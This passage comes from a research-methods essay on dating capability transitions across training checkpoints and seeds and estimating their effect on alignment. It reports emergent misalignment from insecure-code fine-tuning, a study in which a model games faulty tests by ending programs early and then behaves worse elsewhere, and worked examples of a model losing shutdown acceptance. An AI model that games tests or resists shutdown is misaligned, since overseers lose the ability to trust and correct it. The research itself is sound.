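| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 100 | 3.06 | 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 200 | 4.42 | 8 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 200 | 2.29 | 36 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 100 | 1.02 | 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 200 | 1.21 | 12 | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 200 | 1.00 | 32 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 200 | 2.06 | 28 | 87.2% |

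On average, the models had learned 93% of the skill of writing insecure code before the test detected any misalignment. At step 8, DeepSeek-V3.1 could already write insecure code about as well as it ever would, and its answers to unrelated questions were still about as good as the control's. About 30 more steps on the same kind of data added little skill but much more misalignment. The control was trained for the same number of steps, which points to continued training on insecure code, rather than fine-tuning in general, as the cause.

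Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that developers can usually avoid emergent misalignment by stopping training early. OpenAI does not give its customers intermediate checkpoints, so the researchers instead cut GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of the default. The model kept 97.7% of the skill and showed 76.5% less misalignment.

### Does misalignment only look late?

The definition of a "safe" checkpoint makes a late date more likely, because it counts a gap as absent if its p-value is 0.05 or more (chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in 5% or more of cases), and a noisy test can miss a large gap. With seed 100, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base ended 1.34 points below its control, but the gap was not significant (p = 0.205), while a smaller gap of 1.00 in Qwen3-30B-Base was (p < 0.001).

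This can greatly affect estimates of when misalignment began. The other DeepSeek-V3.1-Base run ended with a gap of 2.29 points (p = 0.010), which implies a standard error of about 0.9 points. If earlier checkpoints were equally noisy, a gap of 1.7 points, three-quarters of the final one, would have been classified as safe. The "safe" step of 36 is therefore weak evidence of when misalignment began in that run.

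Schreiber and Goldstein also searched backwards from the end of each run and stopped at the first checkpoint without a significant gap. Suppose the gap is significant at steps 12, 16 and 20, narrowly misses significance at step 24, and is significant again from step 28. The search returns 24 as the last safe step, even though the model was already misaligned at step 12. It would be better to report the size of the gap at every checkpoint, with its uncertainty, and to date the onset by the first gap that reaches a fixed size and persists for two checkpoints.

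Another problem is that the models learned the skill quickly, because they could already write code and the training only had to change which code they wrote. DeepSeek-V3.1 had nearly finished learning it after a fifth of the run, so any slower change would look late. Suppose misalignment grows steadily from the first step and reaches 4 points at step 40, but the test can detect only gaps above 1 point. The test will detect nothing until after step 10. If the model learned the skill by step 8, misalignment will seem to begin after the skill is complete, although both began together.

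Other evidence suggests that misalignment does often start earlier than behaviour shows:

- Schreiber and Goldstein gave early-stopped models hostile instructions, such as a system prompt telling them to be evil. Qwen3-235B, stopped at a "safe" step, then gave misaligned answers 43–48% of the time, close to the fully trained model's 52–53% and far above the control's 21–27%. Much of its misalignment had apparently formed already and was just not visible under ordinary questioning. The early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 stayed much closer to its control.
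- Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tracked seven directions in the internal activity of smaller models, for traits such as honesty and power-seeking. A monitor based on these raised an alarm at or before the point where more than 6% of answers were misaligned in 20 of 24 dangerous runs. "At or before" includes ties, so this does not show how long behaviour lags.
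- Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that in most cases misalignment increased steadily as the error on the narrow task fell, with no obvious point at which the task was finished and misalignment began.

The kind of training data also changes the order. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned their 12 open models on reckless medical advice, all of them became misaligned early. The last safe step, if there was one, came between steps 1 and 4, when training error had fallen by an average of only 38.6% of its eventual drop. Questions about harm and safety overlap with medical advice, so the alignment score partly measured the skill itself. Even with insecure code, two runs became less truthful on a separate test before they had learned much of the skill. One had learned 5.9% of it by step 3, its last safe step, and the other had learned none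 by step 12.

The case for a late onset is strongest for DeepSeek-V3.1. Its final gaps were the largest, so weak tests matter less. With seed 100, the gap stayed near zero up to step 8 and then widened sharply, which steady growth from the start would not produce. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) gives some independent support for the role of continued training. It reports that penalizing certain internal features to prevent emergent misalignment worked for one pass through the data, but that misalignment eventually came back when training continued. For the other models in the table, the 93% average is better read as an upper limit on how late misalignment began.

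None of this tests the kind of capability jump that the sharp left turn hypothesis is about. When a model that can already program learns to leave security holes in code, its behavior changes, but it gains no new means of resisting anyone.

### Changes that come from the data or the method

An alignment curve can also bend because of a superficial feature of the training data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can switch repeatedly between aligned and misaligned behaviour. They collected 6,000 financial questions, each with one risky and one safe answer, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky answers, then safe ones, then risky ones again. Other runs used the opposite order. To measure misalignment, they asked the model eight harmless questions 50 times each.

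Misalignment rose sharply during training on the risky answers, almost vanished after 40 safe examples, and stayed low even when the risky answers returned. On a plot of checkpoints, this looks like a sudden and lasting transition to good behaviour, but the safe answers were also much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the apparent rapid realignment largely disappeared, and they could make a realigned model misaligned again.

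They do not explain why length had this effect. In a capability-jump study, a new capability may change the length and style of a model's answers as well as their content. The researcher should therefore compare answers of similar length to check whether the trend in the alignment score still changes, and should keep the length and style of the training data constant through the transition.

Rao and colleagues also tested whether a change inside the network could be used to tell when the behaviour changed. Turner and colleagues had reported in 2025 that misalignment arrives with a sharp transition in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that researchers train while the rest of the model stays fixed. The test for such a transition compares two differences in the adapter's weights v around step t, v(t+5) − v(t) and v(t−5) − v(t). Their cosine similarity is −1 if the weights are moving in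 a straight line, because the differences then point in opposite directions, and +1 if the weights reverse direction completely.

In the first risky phase, this measure spiked near step 200, but the spike did not match the misalignment scores. Later phases showed only irregular waves, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. The comparison is loose because the spike comes from runs with a very small adapter, while the misalignment curve that Rao and colleagues cite comes from runs with a larger one. They also scored behaviour at only every 25th checkpoint and used a single model. Still, Nghiem's monitor seemed to work and this measure did not, so researchers should test an internal signal against behaviour before using it to date a change.

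### What the order of events can rule out

The order of changes across checkpoints is stronger evidence against the hypothesis than for it. If the alignment score falls well before the capability's mechanism starts to form, the transition did not cause that fall. The capability score alone is not enough to establish this order, because in BERT and in the networks that grokked modular addition, internal changes came before the jump in performance. If the alignment score stays flat through the transition, and the checkpoints are dense and the errors small, then any immediate effect in that run was too small to measure, unless a drift in the opposite direction cancelled it. Such a cancellation is unlikely if the transition is sudden and the drift is slow.

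A fall long after the transition is harder to interpret. It rules out an immediate effect of that size, but the new capability may still have changed what the model learned from later training. The same is true of DeepSeek-V3.1. At step 8 it had the insecure-coding skill without visible misalignment, so the skill alone is not enough to cause it, but we can't tell from that checkpoint whether the next 30 steps would have done the same damage to a model that had not acquired the skill.

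When the two changes coincide, or always occur in the expected order, this gives only limited support to the hypothesis that one causes the other. Howe trained small transformers on artificial languages and found that the previous-token head reliably formed before the model learned to copy, typically by 975 steps in the first set of runs. Howe then designed a language in which attending to the previous token was useful in itself, and trained ten models that could not learn to copy. The head formed in all ten, so its appearance was not enough to bring about copying, even though it had come first every time.

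In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) describe a similar case in alignment. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on coding problems whose tests were wrong, so the model could pass only by cheating, for example by ending the program before the tests ran. As the model learned to cheat, its behaviour also got worse in unrelated situations, such as one in which it could frame a colleague for breaking the law. This did not happen in runs where the model never learned to cheat. From the checkpoint curves, learning to cheat looks very much like the cause of the worse behaviour.

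In another set of runs, Jose and Stastny added an instruction during training that described cheating as acceptable. These models also learned to cheat, but they scored about as well on alignment as models that never had. Both sets of models were equally able to cheat, so the difference in alignment came from the instruction. Comparing checkpoints within the first set of runs could not have revealed this.

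## How much the timing of a transition varies between seeds

Runs with different seeds can help show how a model would have scored without a transition, if they make that transition at different steps. Checkpoints from a single run cannot show this. Suppose one seed's model learns to plan at step 41,000 and another's at step 60,000. At step 50,000 both have had the same amount of training, but only one can plan. This comparison requires transition times that differ enough between seeds for an effect to show, which is the case for only some capabilities.

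### Capabilities that arrive at scattered steps

Baherwani and colleagues tested the PolyPythias runs on a repetition task, in which a model reads a string of numbers, then the same string without its last number, and has to supply that number. At 160 million and 410 million weights, all ten runs could do this by the end of training, but at smaller sizes some runs never learned it. The runs that did learn it did so at widely different steps. Larger models learned it earlier on average.

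Other capabilities also varied, but less. Most models learned fairly early to complete a word that had already appeared in the prompt, even at the smaller sizes. Working out which of two named people a sentence refers to was much harder, and at around 124 million weights, the models trained from most seeds still could not do it.

Each of these dates comes from a single prompt, but when Baherwani and colleagues tried several prompts for the repetition task, the same run passed them at different steps. Their comparison of prompts in the largest models included only the seven of ten seeds that could pass every prompt, although all ten had passed the original one. Some of the apparent spread between seeds may therefore reflect the choice of prompt.

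### Why chance affects the timing

A transformer contains many attention heads, components that control how much information each word receives from each earlier word. Baherwani and colleagues suspected that a capability appears when a few heads settle on the right pattern, and they tested this by patching, which means copying part of one model's internal activity into another:

1. They took the first checkpoint that passed a prompt and the checkpoint just before it.
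2. They ran the prompt through the later checkpoint and recorded the attention pattern of every head.
3. They ran the prompt through the earlier checkpoint, replaced one head's pattern with the recorded one, and noted how much the probability of the right answer rose. They did this for each head in turn.
4. They picked the sixteen heads with the largest rises and replaced all their patterns together.

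The earlier checkpoint recovered most of the difference in probability when it used the sixteen borrowed patterns, although its weights had not changed. In the repetition task, two of the heads had gone from spreading their attention almost evenly to following clear patterns. One now attended to the previous number and the other to the number that the model should copy, and the task needed both.

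The rest of the earlier network could evidently use the right information once it arrived. But the researchers chose the heads by their effect on a prompt and then used the same prompt to show that effect, and the patterns came from a model that had already solved it. So the test identifies a bottleneck, but it doesn't show that the two checkpoints were otherwise alike.

An experiment by Baherwani and colleagues helps explain why this bottleneck makes timing random. They trained small transformers on an artificial task in which each output depended on three of sixteen input bits. The error stayed flat for long stretches and dropped suddenly whenever some heads learned to attend to the right three bits for an output. The order and timing of these drops varied between seeds. When the researchers pushed the heads to attend to the right bits, the flat stretches vanished and the network learned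 almost immediately. Adding more heads also helped, perhaps because each head searches separately. That would explain why larger models tend to acquire capabilities earlier.

This evidence is encouraging for comparisons between seeds, because if timing depends on when a few attention heads happen to learn a pattern, an early run and a late run may differ little in other ways. But it covers only elementary skills in models with fewer than a billion weights, and learning to plan may depend on much more than attention.

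### Runs that never acquire the capability

F(t) is the share of seeds that have made the transition by step t. A researcher who tests only finished models learns F at the last step but not at earlier steps. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, measured this final share for models of many sizes.

They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested them on 40 digits, with 200 seeds at each size. At many sizes the runs fell into two clusters, one with high accuracy on the longer sums and one with low accuracy. As the models grew, the share of successful runs mostly rose smoothly, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. Anyone who trained one model per size would probably have seen a sudden breakthrough at some particular size. (One real jump did occur, between two and three layers, which Zhao and colleagues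 interpret as the minimum the task requires.)

Training hundreds of large language models from scratch would have cost too much, so the researchers took trained Qwen2.5 models and replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the layer that turns the model's internal activity into words with random ones. They then trained the whole model further on mixtures of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. Each new set of random weights counted as a seed. They report 80 seeds for each mixture, though an appendix gives 20 for the larger model.

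When 5% of the training data came from MMLU, most copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored close to zero because they did not answer in the required format. With 10%, the copies split into a cluster near zero and a cluster at or above 25%, the score for guessing. With more than 20%, all 80 copies scored roughly at the guessing rate or better. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did so consistently at 10%.

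With 10% MMLU data, the clusters also appeared in the error on the exam questions, which is a continuous measure, so they did not come from scoring answers as simply right or wrong. The error on the training text had a smooth distribution across seeds, with a single peak. Runs can therefore perform similarly overall but differ sharply on one skill, which is what a comparison between seeds needs.

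Copies made by partial reinitialization probably vary less than independent runs would, because they all inherit the same pretrained weights outside the replaced parts. They are also relearning something the original model could do, and a relearned skill may not affect behaviour in the same way as a new one.

A run without the capability may acquire it later, or it may have learned a different solution. Zhao and colleagues also trained models to turn statements into questions. The training examples fit two rules, either moving the main verb's auxiliary, which is correct in English, or moving whichever auxiliary comes first. On sentences where the rules disagree, most six-layer models scored 100% after 600,000 steps, but some scored 0% because they had learned the wrong rule and applied it consistently. A comparison that used these models as controls would include the effect of the wrong rule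 as well as the absence of the right one.

### Transitions with little variation

The PolyPythias runs that learn repetition at different times develop something simpler, heads that attend to the previous word, at about the same time. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, looked for these heads in nine seeds at each of four sizes. They appeared at around step 1,000 in every case, with the expected onset between steps 512 and 2,000, although their position in the network varied. The public checkpoints are too sparse at this stage of training to show small differences in timing.

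Such an early transition is also a poor candidate for comparing seeds because its timing varies little between seeds, while the models' predictions vary a lot at that stage of training. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) reports that the similarity of the Pythia models' predictions across seeds fell sharply between steps 256 and 2,000 and then slowly recovered.

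Induction heads, which do the copying, also form on a fairly predictable schedule. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted this formula to 35 models:

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

U is the step at which the heads begin to form, B is the number of text sequences in each training step, and C is the length of each sequence. Model size made no significant difference. When the researchers converted steps into amounts of text, predicted and observed values had a correlation of 0.986. They trained six configurations with three seeds each. If their table gives base-10 logarithms, as the formula implies, the standard deviation between seeds was only about 2% to 16% of the transition time.

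Studies of grokking disagree more about this variation. Manir and Rupa's transition times differed almost tenfold between seeds. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (Kataria, 2026) found much less variation. Kataria trained small networks on modular addition and division in 384 configurations, then repeated ten of them with five seeds each. The median coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 8%, and the reported maximum was 18%, for a configuration near the boundary where some runs fail to grok within the allowed 150,000 steps.

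The paper's list of the ten configurations does not fit that maximum. It includes a very fast configuration with a coefficient of variation of 68% and omits the one that supposedly had 18%. The 68% reflects a standard deviation of only 238 steps around a mean of 350, among the four of five runs that grokked. Times of 200, 200, 300 and 700 steps would fit those figures.

Kataria also estimates that initialization explains only 1–2% of the variance in the logarithm of grokking time. That variance includes the effects of changing the learning rate and the amount of data, which moved the delay between memorizing and grokking from 100 steps to over 100,000. Seeds may therefore still have a sizable effect once the recipe is fixed.

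Differences in the training recipes probably explain much of the disagreement. Manir and Rupa trained on 20% of the possible additions, while Kataria never used less than 30% and found that grokking came much later with less data. Kataria also used the whole training set at every step, so the order of the data could not affect the timing.

The training recipe can affect how much the timing of a transition varies between seeds. In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) described training as a series of moves between hidden states. They computed 14 statistics of a network's weights at each checkpoint and fitted a statistical model that sorted the checkpoints into a few states. Among 40 runs on modular addition, some went through extra states and learned the task thousands of epochs later than others. When the researchers added layer normalization, which keeps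 signals inside the network at a steady scale, and used smaller batches, the network learned about 30 times faster and its timing no longer depended noticeably on the seed.

Researchers could also widen the spread of transition times on purpose by removing components that stabilize training. When Hu and colleagues did this to an image classifier, runs on the faster path took 3,530 steps on average and runs on the slower path took 7,260. However, the unstable training might also change the alignment score.

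The more slowly an effect appears, the more transition times need to vary between seeds for a study to detect it. In the invented example, a coefficient of variation of 8% around step 41,000 is a standard deviation of about 3,300 steps. If transition times follow a bell curve, the earliest and latest of ten runs will be about 10,000 steps apart on average, and two runs picked at random about 3,700. This spread is enough to detect an immediate drop in shutdown acceptance, because the model needs at most 2,000 steps to learn to plan, but it is too little for an effect that takes 10,000 steps to build up.

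### Using the public runs

PolyPythias is a good place to start because researchers can use it to compare the timing of a transition across seeds without training any models. Van der Wal and colleagues released the shuffled training data for each seed, so a researcher can check whether a run with an early transition had seen more relevant text. Each new seed changes both the initial weights and the make-up of the batches, so researchers cannot tell from the collection which of the two changed the timing.

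The best capability to study is one whose timing differs between seeds, but the timing of many internal changes in these models varies little. Van der Wal and colleagues applied Hu's method to the runs. In the models with 160 million parameters, the statistics of the weights changed state at about steps 2,000, 18,000, 61,000 and 100,000, and no change varied by more than about 1,600 steps between seeds. They warn that the early changes may be too consistent to reveal any link with the mechanisms forming at the time. In the models with 410 million parameters, by contrast, the first change came at about step 18,000, give or take 22,600 steps, even with the two unstable runs excluded.

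Researchers should report results with and without those two runs, seeds 3 and 4. Their weights departed from the usual training trajectory long before their accuracy fell, so an unusual transition time in either run may result from instability that also affects the alignment score.

The models are also too weak, at every size, to do better than chance on several of the harder multiple-choice tests, so the available transitions involve simple skills such as repetition. Ten runs of a far larger model, Llama-2-7B, exist, but their checkpoints were not public when van der Wal and colleagues described them in 2025. Alignment scores for small models also have to be simple, and simple scores can be unreliable. The gender-bias scores, for example, varied a lot between seeds, which the researchers attribute more to poor tests than to real differences in bias.

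### Real and apparent differences between seeds

Two equally good models can get different scores because they happen to fail on different test questions. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained an image classifier 60,000 times with different seeds. The best and worst fully trained runs differed by 1.4 percentage points in accuracy. But when Jordan split the 10,000 test images into two halves, the runs in the top quarter on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other.

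Jordan estimated that the runs' true accuracy, meaning accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images, had a standard deviation of 0.033 points, compared with about 0.15 on the actual test set. Nearly all the apparent differences between runs therefore came from chance in which test images each run got right.

Differences in alignment scores between seeds are more likely to be real, because Jordan found real differences under conditions that resemble those of alignment research. The true standard deviation was 0.52 points when training lasted 4 passes through the data instead of 64, and a capability-jump study tests models in the middle of training. Unstable fine-tuning of a large BERT model produced a true standard deviation of 2.08 points, compared with 0.21 for a smaller BERT. Differences also grew when test images were unlike the training images, such as sketches instead of photographs,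 and alignment tests often put a model in situations unlike its training.

A researcher can settle the matter for a particular score with a split-half check. Every run takes the same alignment test at the same step. The researcher divides the test items at random into two halves and checks whether runs that do well on one half also do well on the other. If A and B are a run's scores on the two halves, and luck on one half is independent of luck on the other, then across runs

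Cov(A, B) = σ²_real

Corr(A, B) = σ²_real / (σ²_real + σ²_luck)

Here σ_real is the standard deviation of the runs' true scores, and σ_luck is the standard deviation that luck adds to the score on one half.

If ten models would each accept shutdown in 90% of all possible games, and each plays 200, chance alone will give their scores a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, and the highest and lowest scores will typically be more than 6 points apart. The split-half correlation, between the models' scores on one half of the games and their scores on the other, should be near zero. If the models' true rates instead had a standard deviation of 3 points, chance would add a standard deviation of about 3 points to the scores on each half of 100 games, and the correlation should be near 0.5.

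Near-identical test items belong in the same half, since otherwise shared luck will look like a real difference between runs. Averaging over many random splits makes the result depend less on any one split, but it cannot make up for having few runs. With ten runs and no real differences between them, a single split will still give a correlation stronger than 0.63, positive or negative, about one time in twenty.

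A high correlation shows that the runs really differ, but the cause may be unrelated to the transition. Running the check at a step before any seed has begun to develop the capability helps, because real differences at that point must have another source.

Transition times need the same check, because Baherwani's dates changed with the prompt. The researcher can split the prompts in half and date every run's transition separately on each half. If the seeds that transition early on one half don't also transition early on the other, the dates mostly reflect the prompts, and the study has no usable variation in timing.

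## Estimating the effect from differences in timing

Until a run makes its transition, its score changes only because of continued training. If another run with the same recipe has already made the transition and its score falls further over the same steps, the extra fall is an estimate of the transition's effect.

Suppose two small models learn to plan, run A at step 4,000 and run B at step 8,000, and a researcher records how often each accepts shutdown:

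| Step | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 90% | 89% |
| 6,000 | 70% | 84% |
| 10,000 | 66% | 66% |

Between steps 2,000 and 6,000, A fell by 20 points and B by 5. B could not plan yet, so its 5-point fall is drift. If A drifted by the same amount, learning to plan caused the other 15 points of its fall, and the estimated effect is −15. Economists call this method difference-in-differences, because it subtracts one group's change from another's.

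### Two ways to plot the runs

The researcher can plot these scores by training step or by the number of steps since each run's transition. On a plot by training step, a change that the recipe makes in every run, such as a learning-rate cut, appears at the same step in every curve. An effect of the transition appears at a different step in each curve, so averaging the curves hides it. The mean of A and B falls from 89.5 to 77 to 66, which looks like steady drift, even though A lost most of its points in the first interval and B in the second.

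Plotting scores by steps since each run's transition makes the transition's effect easier to see but does not remove drift. The effects line up across runs, while events that the recipe fixes at particular training steps are spread out. Two thousand steps before learning to plan, A scored 90 and B scored 84. Two thousand steps afterwards, they scored 70 and 66. The average fell by 19 points, more than the estimate of 15, because the fall also includes drift over the 4,000 steps of training in between.

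The right-hand side of such a plot can also be misleading. If training ends at step 10,000, A has 6,000 steps after its transition and B has only 2,000, so any average beyond 2,000 steps comes from A alone. A bend there may appear only because B is no longer in the average. A good compromise is to plot each run's raw scores by training step, and the difference-in-differences estimates, which have drift removed, by steps since the transition.

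### Deriving the estimate

In the notation used earlier, with a subscript for the run, the effect on A at step 6,000 is

Y_A(6,000; 4,000) − Y_A(6,000; ∞)

The researcher measured the first term, 70. To fill in the other, difference-in-differences assumes parallel trends, meaning that the two runs would have changed equally if neither had made the transition:

Y_A(6,000; ∞) − Y_A(2,000; ∞) = Y_B(6,000; ∞) − Y_B(2,000; ∞)

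It also assumes no anticipation (a coming transition has not yet affected the score), so A's score at step 2,000 and B's scores at steps 2,000 and 6,000 can replace the terms with ∞:

Y_A(6,000; ∞) = 90 + (84 − 89) = 85

The effect is 70 − 85 = −15. With many runs, the researcher averages the changes in each group, and the two assumptions need to hold only on average.

Comparing the runs only at step 6,000 would have given −14, because A started one point ahead. Difference-in-differences cancels any such constant gap. In *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022) model the outcome without treatment as the sum of a fixed level for each unit, a change over time that all units share, and noise. Under this model, treating units with high levels earlier does not bias the estimate, but treating units whose outcomes would have changed differently without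 it does.

Whether two trends are parallel also depends on the scale. If the comparison run drifts from 80% to 70% and the early run starts at 98%, an equal drift in percentage points would take the early run to 88%. An equal drift in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of accepting shutdown) would take it only to 96.6%. For A and B the scale makes little difference because they started close together. Using log-odds changes the estimate of A's missing score from 85% to 85.4%.

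Hotta, Kobashi and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem in *Loop Before You Leap*, where they compared how much different networks' scores on a grammar test fell when image captions replaced half of the training text. A 12-layer network's score fell from 75.21% to 71.37%, and a 48-layer network's from 70.80% to 68.64%. They could not tell whether the deeper network lost less because of its design or because it started lower. Choosing comparison runs with similar starting scores avoids most of this problem.

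### Comparison runs that have already made the transition

B makes its transition at step 8,000, and its effect can be estimated using A as the comparison. Between steps 6,000 and 10,000, B fell by 18 points and A by 4, which gives −14. This is close to the earlier −15, but it requires another assumption, that A's own effect stayed constant over the interval. A could already plan throughout, so its 4-point fall includes any change in that effect.

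de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille (2021), in *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, work through a case with the same structure. In terms of runs A and B, their algebra gives

−14 = (B's effect at 10,000) − (A's effect at 10,000 − A's effect at 6,000)

If A's effect stayed at −15, the bracketed term for A is zero and B's effect is −14. If A's effect grew from −15 to −21 over those steps, B's effect is −20. Every run had gone through the transition by step 10,000, which left none for measuring drift, so the table fits both possibilities.

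The error can even reverse the sign of the estimate. Suppose there is no drift, and learning to plan lowers shutdown acceptance by 5 points after 2,000 steps and by 30 points after 6,000, because the harm comes from later learning. A then scores 90, 85 and 60, and B scores 89, 89 and 84. Between steps 6,000 and 10,000, B falls by 5 points and A by 25, so the estimated effect on B is +20 points, even though the transition lowered acceptance in both runs.

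Economists met this problem in studies of staggered adoption, where different places adopt the same policy at different times. Their standard tool was a regression with one constant for each place, one for each period, and a single coefficient for the policy. Goodman-Bacon proved in 2021 that this coefficient is a weighted average of many two-group comparisons. In some of them, now called "forbidden comparisons", the controls are places that already have the policy. With two runs and three checkpoints, the regression gives equal weight to the legitimate comparison and the forbidden one. The estimate for A and B would be −14.5, which is harmless, but in the example with the growing effect it would be +7.5, the average of −5 and +20.

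Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, avoid the regression. They estimate a separate effect for each group of units that start treatment together, at each later period, and average these afterwards with weights that the researcher chooses. The comparison group contains units that never get the treatment or, if every unit eventually does, units that have not had it yet. For a run r with transition time T, the effect k steps later is

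[Y_r(T+k) − Y_r(b)] − average of [Y_c(T+k) − Y_c(b)] over the comparison runs c

Callaway and Sant'Anna set b to the last period before treatment. In a capability-jump study, b should be a checkpoint saved before run r begins to develop the mechanism, and the comparison runs should not have begun to develop it by step T+k.

Under this rule, the last run to make the transition has no comparison unless some runs never make it. For A, the estimate stops shortly before step 8,000, so the study can't estimate the effect 6,000 steps after A's transition. Runs that never learn the capability could extend the comparison, but they may have learned a different solution to the task, as some of Zhao's models did. A researcher who doubts those runs can use a version of parallel trends, described by Roth and colleagues, that covers only units that eventually get the treatment, and accept the shorter horizon.

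Alternatively, the researcher can use imputation, fitting a constant for each run and each step to only the scores from before the transitions, then using those constants to predict what each run would have scored later without the transition. The prediction for A at step 6,000 is again 85. With more checkpoints, imputation can reduce noise because it uses all the earlier scores instead of a single baseline, but the trends then have to be parallel over that whole period.

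Forbidden comparisons may distort results less in practice than the algebra suggests. In *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, Hull (2026) used AI agents to rerun 1,430 analyses from 116 economics papers. Switching from the regression to Callaway and Sant'Anna's method changed the sign in 14.9% of comparisons, and switching to imputation did so in 12.0%. Much of this was noise, since the sign changed and the two estimates differed significantly in only 3.9% and 2.8% of comparisons, respectively. The safer methods were also less precise, with standard errors on average 40% larger for Callaway and Sant'Anna's method and 9% larger for imputation.

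The regression is riskier for capability-jump studies than for the analyses in Hull's sample. On average, about 40% of the units in those analyses never got the treatment, whereas every run may eventually learn to plan. The regression also goes wrong mainly when effects keep growing, and whether the effect grows is one of the things a capability-jump study is meant to measure. Imputation seems the better default when runs are scarce.

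### What a study of memorization assumed

Lesci and colleagues used difference-in-differences on checkpoints of the public Pythia models to measure memorization. The treatment was training on a passage, and the units were passages rather than runs. They took 14,300 passages from the training data and 2,000 that the models had not trained on, and recorded the probability the models assigned to each passage at 96 checkpoints. Since checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, they treated all passages from the same 1,000 steps as if the models had trained on them at the same time.

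Here, parallel trends means that the training passages would have become easier to predict at the same average rate as the held-out ones if the model had not trained on them. No anticipation means that training on a passage does not affect how well the model predicts it beforehand. Lesci and colleagues then averaged the effects by the number of steps since the model had seen each passage. Memorization levelled off after about 25,000 steps, and the smallest model, with 70 million weights, retained none.

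Both assumptions are easy to accept here because the developers had shuffled the data, so chance decided which passages the model saw early. With a perfectly random split, Lesci and colleagues could have compared trained and held-out passages at a single checkpoint. They preferred difference-in-differences because it is usually less noisy and also works when the two sets differ by a constant amount (for instance, because developers removed duplicates from only one).

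Comparisons between runs do not warrant the same confidence. A capability-jump study has perhaps ten runs to compare instead of thousands of passages, and nobody assigns the step at which the transition occurs. The researcher also has to estimate when it occurred, whereas training records show when the model saw a passage.

The no-anticipation assumption is the easier one to violate. Suppose a half-formed ability to plan had caused 2 of the 5 points that B lost by step 6,000. The real drift would then be 3 points, A would have scored 87 without the transition, and the effect would be −17. If the mechanism begins to act in the comparison runs before their transitions, the estimate is usually too small. Choosing comparison runs whose transitions are still far off reduces this error but leaves fewer runs.

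As for parallel trends, language models that differ only in their seeds develop differently during training. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* reports that, after an early divergence, predictions from different seeds became similar again faster in larger models and never did in the smaller ones. Models also agreed sooner and more reliably on frequent words and function words, such as "the", than on rare words and content words. An alignment score that depends on rare words may therefore change differently in each run. This adds noise to the estimate, and also biases it if the differences are related to when each run learns to plan.

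### Checking the assumptions

Researchers can't test the parallel trends assumption directly, because it concerns the scores that the early runs would have had without their transitions. They usually check whether the runs moved in parallel before the transitions. In the example, the researcher would compare A and B at every checkpoint up to step 2,000. A gap that was already widening suggests that some of the later difference would have appeared anyway.

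Finding no significant difference in earlier trends proves little. Roth and colleagues warn that such tests often miss real differences, and that publishing only studies that pass can distort the results further. They describe a more informative approach, which assumes that trends diverge no faster after the treatment than before it. If the gap between A and B had changed by at most 1 point per 1,000 steps early on, it could have changed by up to 4 points between steps 2,000 and 6,000. The estimate of −15 then becomes a range from −19 to −11. If the early gap had changed four times as fast, the range would include zero.

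Callaway and Sant'Anna applied their method to the effect of minimum wage increases on teenage employment in the United States from 2001 to 2007, when states raised their minimums at different dates. They estimated that the increases reduced employment. However, their test rejected the assumption of parallel trends even after they allowed for differences between places, and they advise readers to interpret the findings with care.

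A placebo date is a made-up transition time. The researcher might pretend that A learned to plan at step 1,000 and estimate the "effect" at step 2,000, using only scores from before the mechanism began to form. The answer should be near zero. Another version keeps the real dates but shuffles them among the runs many times. Unless the true assignment gives a more extreme estimate than most of the shuffled ones, the result could easily be chance. The shuffling test needs a reasonable number of runs. There are only six ways to divide four runs into two early and two late, so even the most extreme estimate would come up by luck one time in six. With ten runs, there are 252 ways to divide them into five early and five late.

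The researcher can also repeat the analysis with a capability unrelated to the hypothesis. Suppose the study uses the step at which each run learned to repeat a string of numbers, which should not make a model resist shutdown. If the estimate is again about −15, something about fast-learning runs probably lowers shutdown acceptance, whatever they learn. The check works only if the runs that learn to plan early are not always the ones that learn repetition early. Otherwise, repetition will seem to lower shutdown acceptance even if planning is the real cause.

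### Why the timing is not random

A run's initial weights can affect more than its transition time. The same weights might let A learn to plan early and make it quicker to overwrite its earlier training. A would then lose shutdown acceptance faster than B even if it never learned to plan. If A's own drift were 10 points instead of B's 5, the effect would be −10, and the other 5 points of the estimate would be bias. The order of the data can cause the same kind of bias, because a run that happens to get many examples of planning early may also get more text about evading control.

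Because chance assigns seeds to runs, comparing two seeds gives a fair estimate of the effect of changing the seed. It does not isolate the effect of the transition time, because the seed also changes everything else about the run. The two unstable PolyPythias runs are an extreme case. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) found that the final predictions of these runs were unusually far from those of the other seeds.

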